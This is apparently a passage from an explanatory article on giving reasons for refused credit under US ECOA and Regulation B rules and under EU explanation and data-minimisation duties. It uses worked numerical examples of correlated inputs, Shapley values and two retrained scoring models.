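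Preserving predictions can defeat the purpose of removing an input. In the network that outputs B × C, the editor can switch off B and use A × C instead without changing any prediction. The bank would no longer use column B but would still use the same information, and an indirect-influence audit would detect this.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires US lenders to give applicants the principal reasons for refusing them credit. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, those reasons must accurately describe factors the lender "actually considered or scored". A lender can't leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The Bureau considers more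 than four reasons unlikely to help the applicant.

The commentary accepts two methods for choosing reasons, and any other method whose results are substantially similar. Both methods compare the applicant's score on each factor with an average, either for all applicants or for those who only just passed, and the largest shortfalls are the reasons. In a linear model, the shortfall from the average for all applicants equals the factor's interventional Shapley value. Unlike linear and additive models, an ordinary deep network has no separate score for each factor, and the commentary doesn't explain how to judge whether another method's results are similar enough. Conditional Shapley values are risky because they can assign a nonzero value to a column that the model never scored.

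The two accepted methods can give different results even for a simple model. Suppose an applicant scores 20 points for income and 25 for length of credit history. Compared with the average for all applicants, say 35 on both, the larger shortfall is in income, at 15 points against 10. Compared with the average for applicants who only just passed, say 28 for income and 36 for credit history, the larger shortfall is in credit history, at 11 points against 8.

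Redundant columns can also keep a principal reason off the list. Suppose five income columns each lower an applicant's score by 8 points, and four unrelated factors lower it by 15, 12, 11 and 10. A list of the top four columns would leave out income, although the income columns together lowered the score by 40 points. A lender can avoid this by adding up the effects of columns that measure the same thing before ranking them.

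The CFPB withdrew two circulars on applying these rules to AI on May 12, 2025, as its *Withdrawn Guidance* list shows. The first, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), dealt with decisions based on complex algorithms. The second stated that lenders using AI could not rely on the checklist in the CFPB's sample forms if the listed reasons were inaccurate. The CFPB called the withdrawals "not necessarily final", as America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* reports, but decided not to enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime.

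The duty comes from the law and its regulation, not from the circulars. The Bureau amended that regulation in April 2026, effective July 21. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) lists three changes, none of which concerns refusal notices. Under the copy of the regulation that CustomsMobile checked in late August, a lender still can't tick the closest reason on the form if it isn't the factor actually used.

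### One refused loan and two models

Suppose a bank scores applicants on income and on their debt-to-income ratio, the share of income that goes to debt payments. Income averages 50,000 a year with a standard deviation of 15,000, and the ratio averages 30% with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. Their correlation is −0.9. Write z₁ and z₂ for the number of standard deviations by which an applicant's income and ratio exceed the average. The bank trains a model in March and retrains it in September:

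March score = 30·z₁ − 10·z₂

September score = 10·z₁ − 30·z₂.

Both models reject applicants who score below −25. Their scores have a correlation of 0.97, so they make the same decision for most applicants. But retraining has reversed the importance of the two inputs, as it often does when inputs are correlated. One applicant earns 35,000 a year and pays 13,300 a year toward debts, a ratio of 38%. Both models give this applicant a score of −40.

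| | March model | September model |
|---|---|---|
| Largest shortfall from the average applicant | income, 30 points | ratio, 30 points |
| Income needed for approval if the ratio stays at 38% | 42,500 | 57,500 |
| Income needed for approval if debt payments stay at 13,300 | 39,700 | 38,400 |
| Debt payments needed for approval at the present income | 9,100 | 11,900 |
| Decisions that change when income is fixed | 9% | 3% |
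| Decisions that change when the ratio is fixed | 3% | 9% |

(The last two rows assume normally distributed inputs and use the constant that changes the fewest decisions.)

If the bank gave only one reason in a US notice, it would have to cite income in March and the ratio in September. Both notices would be correct, because each has to describe the model used for that decision. This requirement also means the bank couldn't use an importance ranking averaged over many retrained models. It could give both reasons each time if the 10-point shortfall also counted as a principal reason.

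For an EU explanation, the bank could report what would have led to approval. If it changed income but kept the ratio of debt payments to income fixed, it would be describing someone whose debt payments rose with their income, and the income needed for approval would differ by 15,000 between the March and September models. With debt payments held constant, the difference is only 1,300. The models still differ on debt payments, which the applicant would have to cut by 4,200 a year under the March model but by only 1,400 under the September one. The bank therefore has to keep the March model if it wants to explain March decisions after September.

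In a data minimization audit at the 5% level, the March model would fail because of the ratio and the September model because of income. At the 1% level, both would pass. None of these results shows whether the task needs both inputs, so the bank would have to retrain without them to find out.

If the model stayed accurate with either the income column or the ratio removed, the bank would still have to choose which to drop. Dropping the income column would not reduce the data the bank collects, because it needs income to calculate the ratio. If it dropped the ratio, it could stop asking about debt payments. Data minimization therefore favors dropping the ratio, even though the September model relies on it most.
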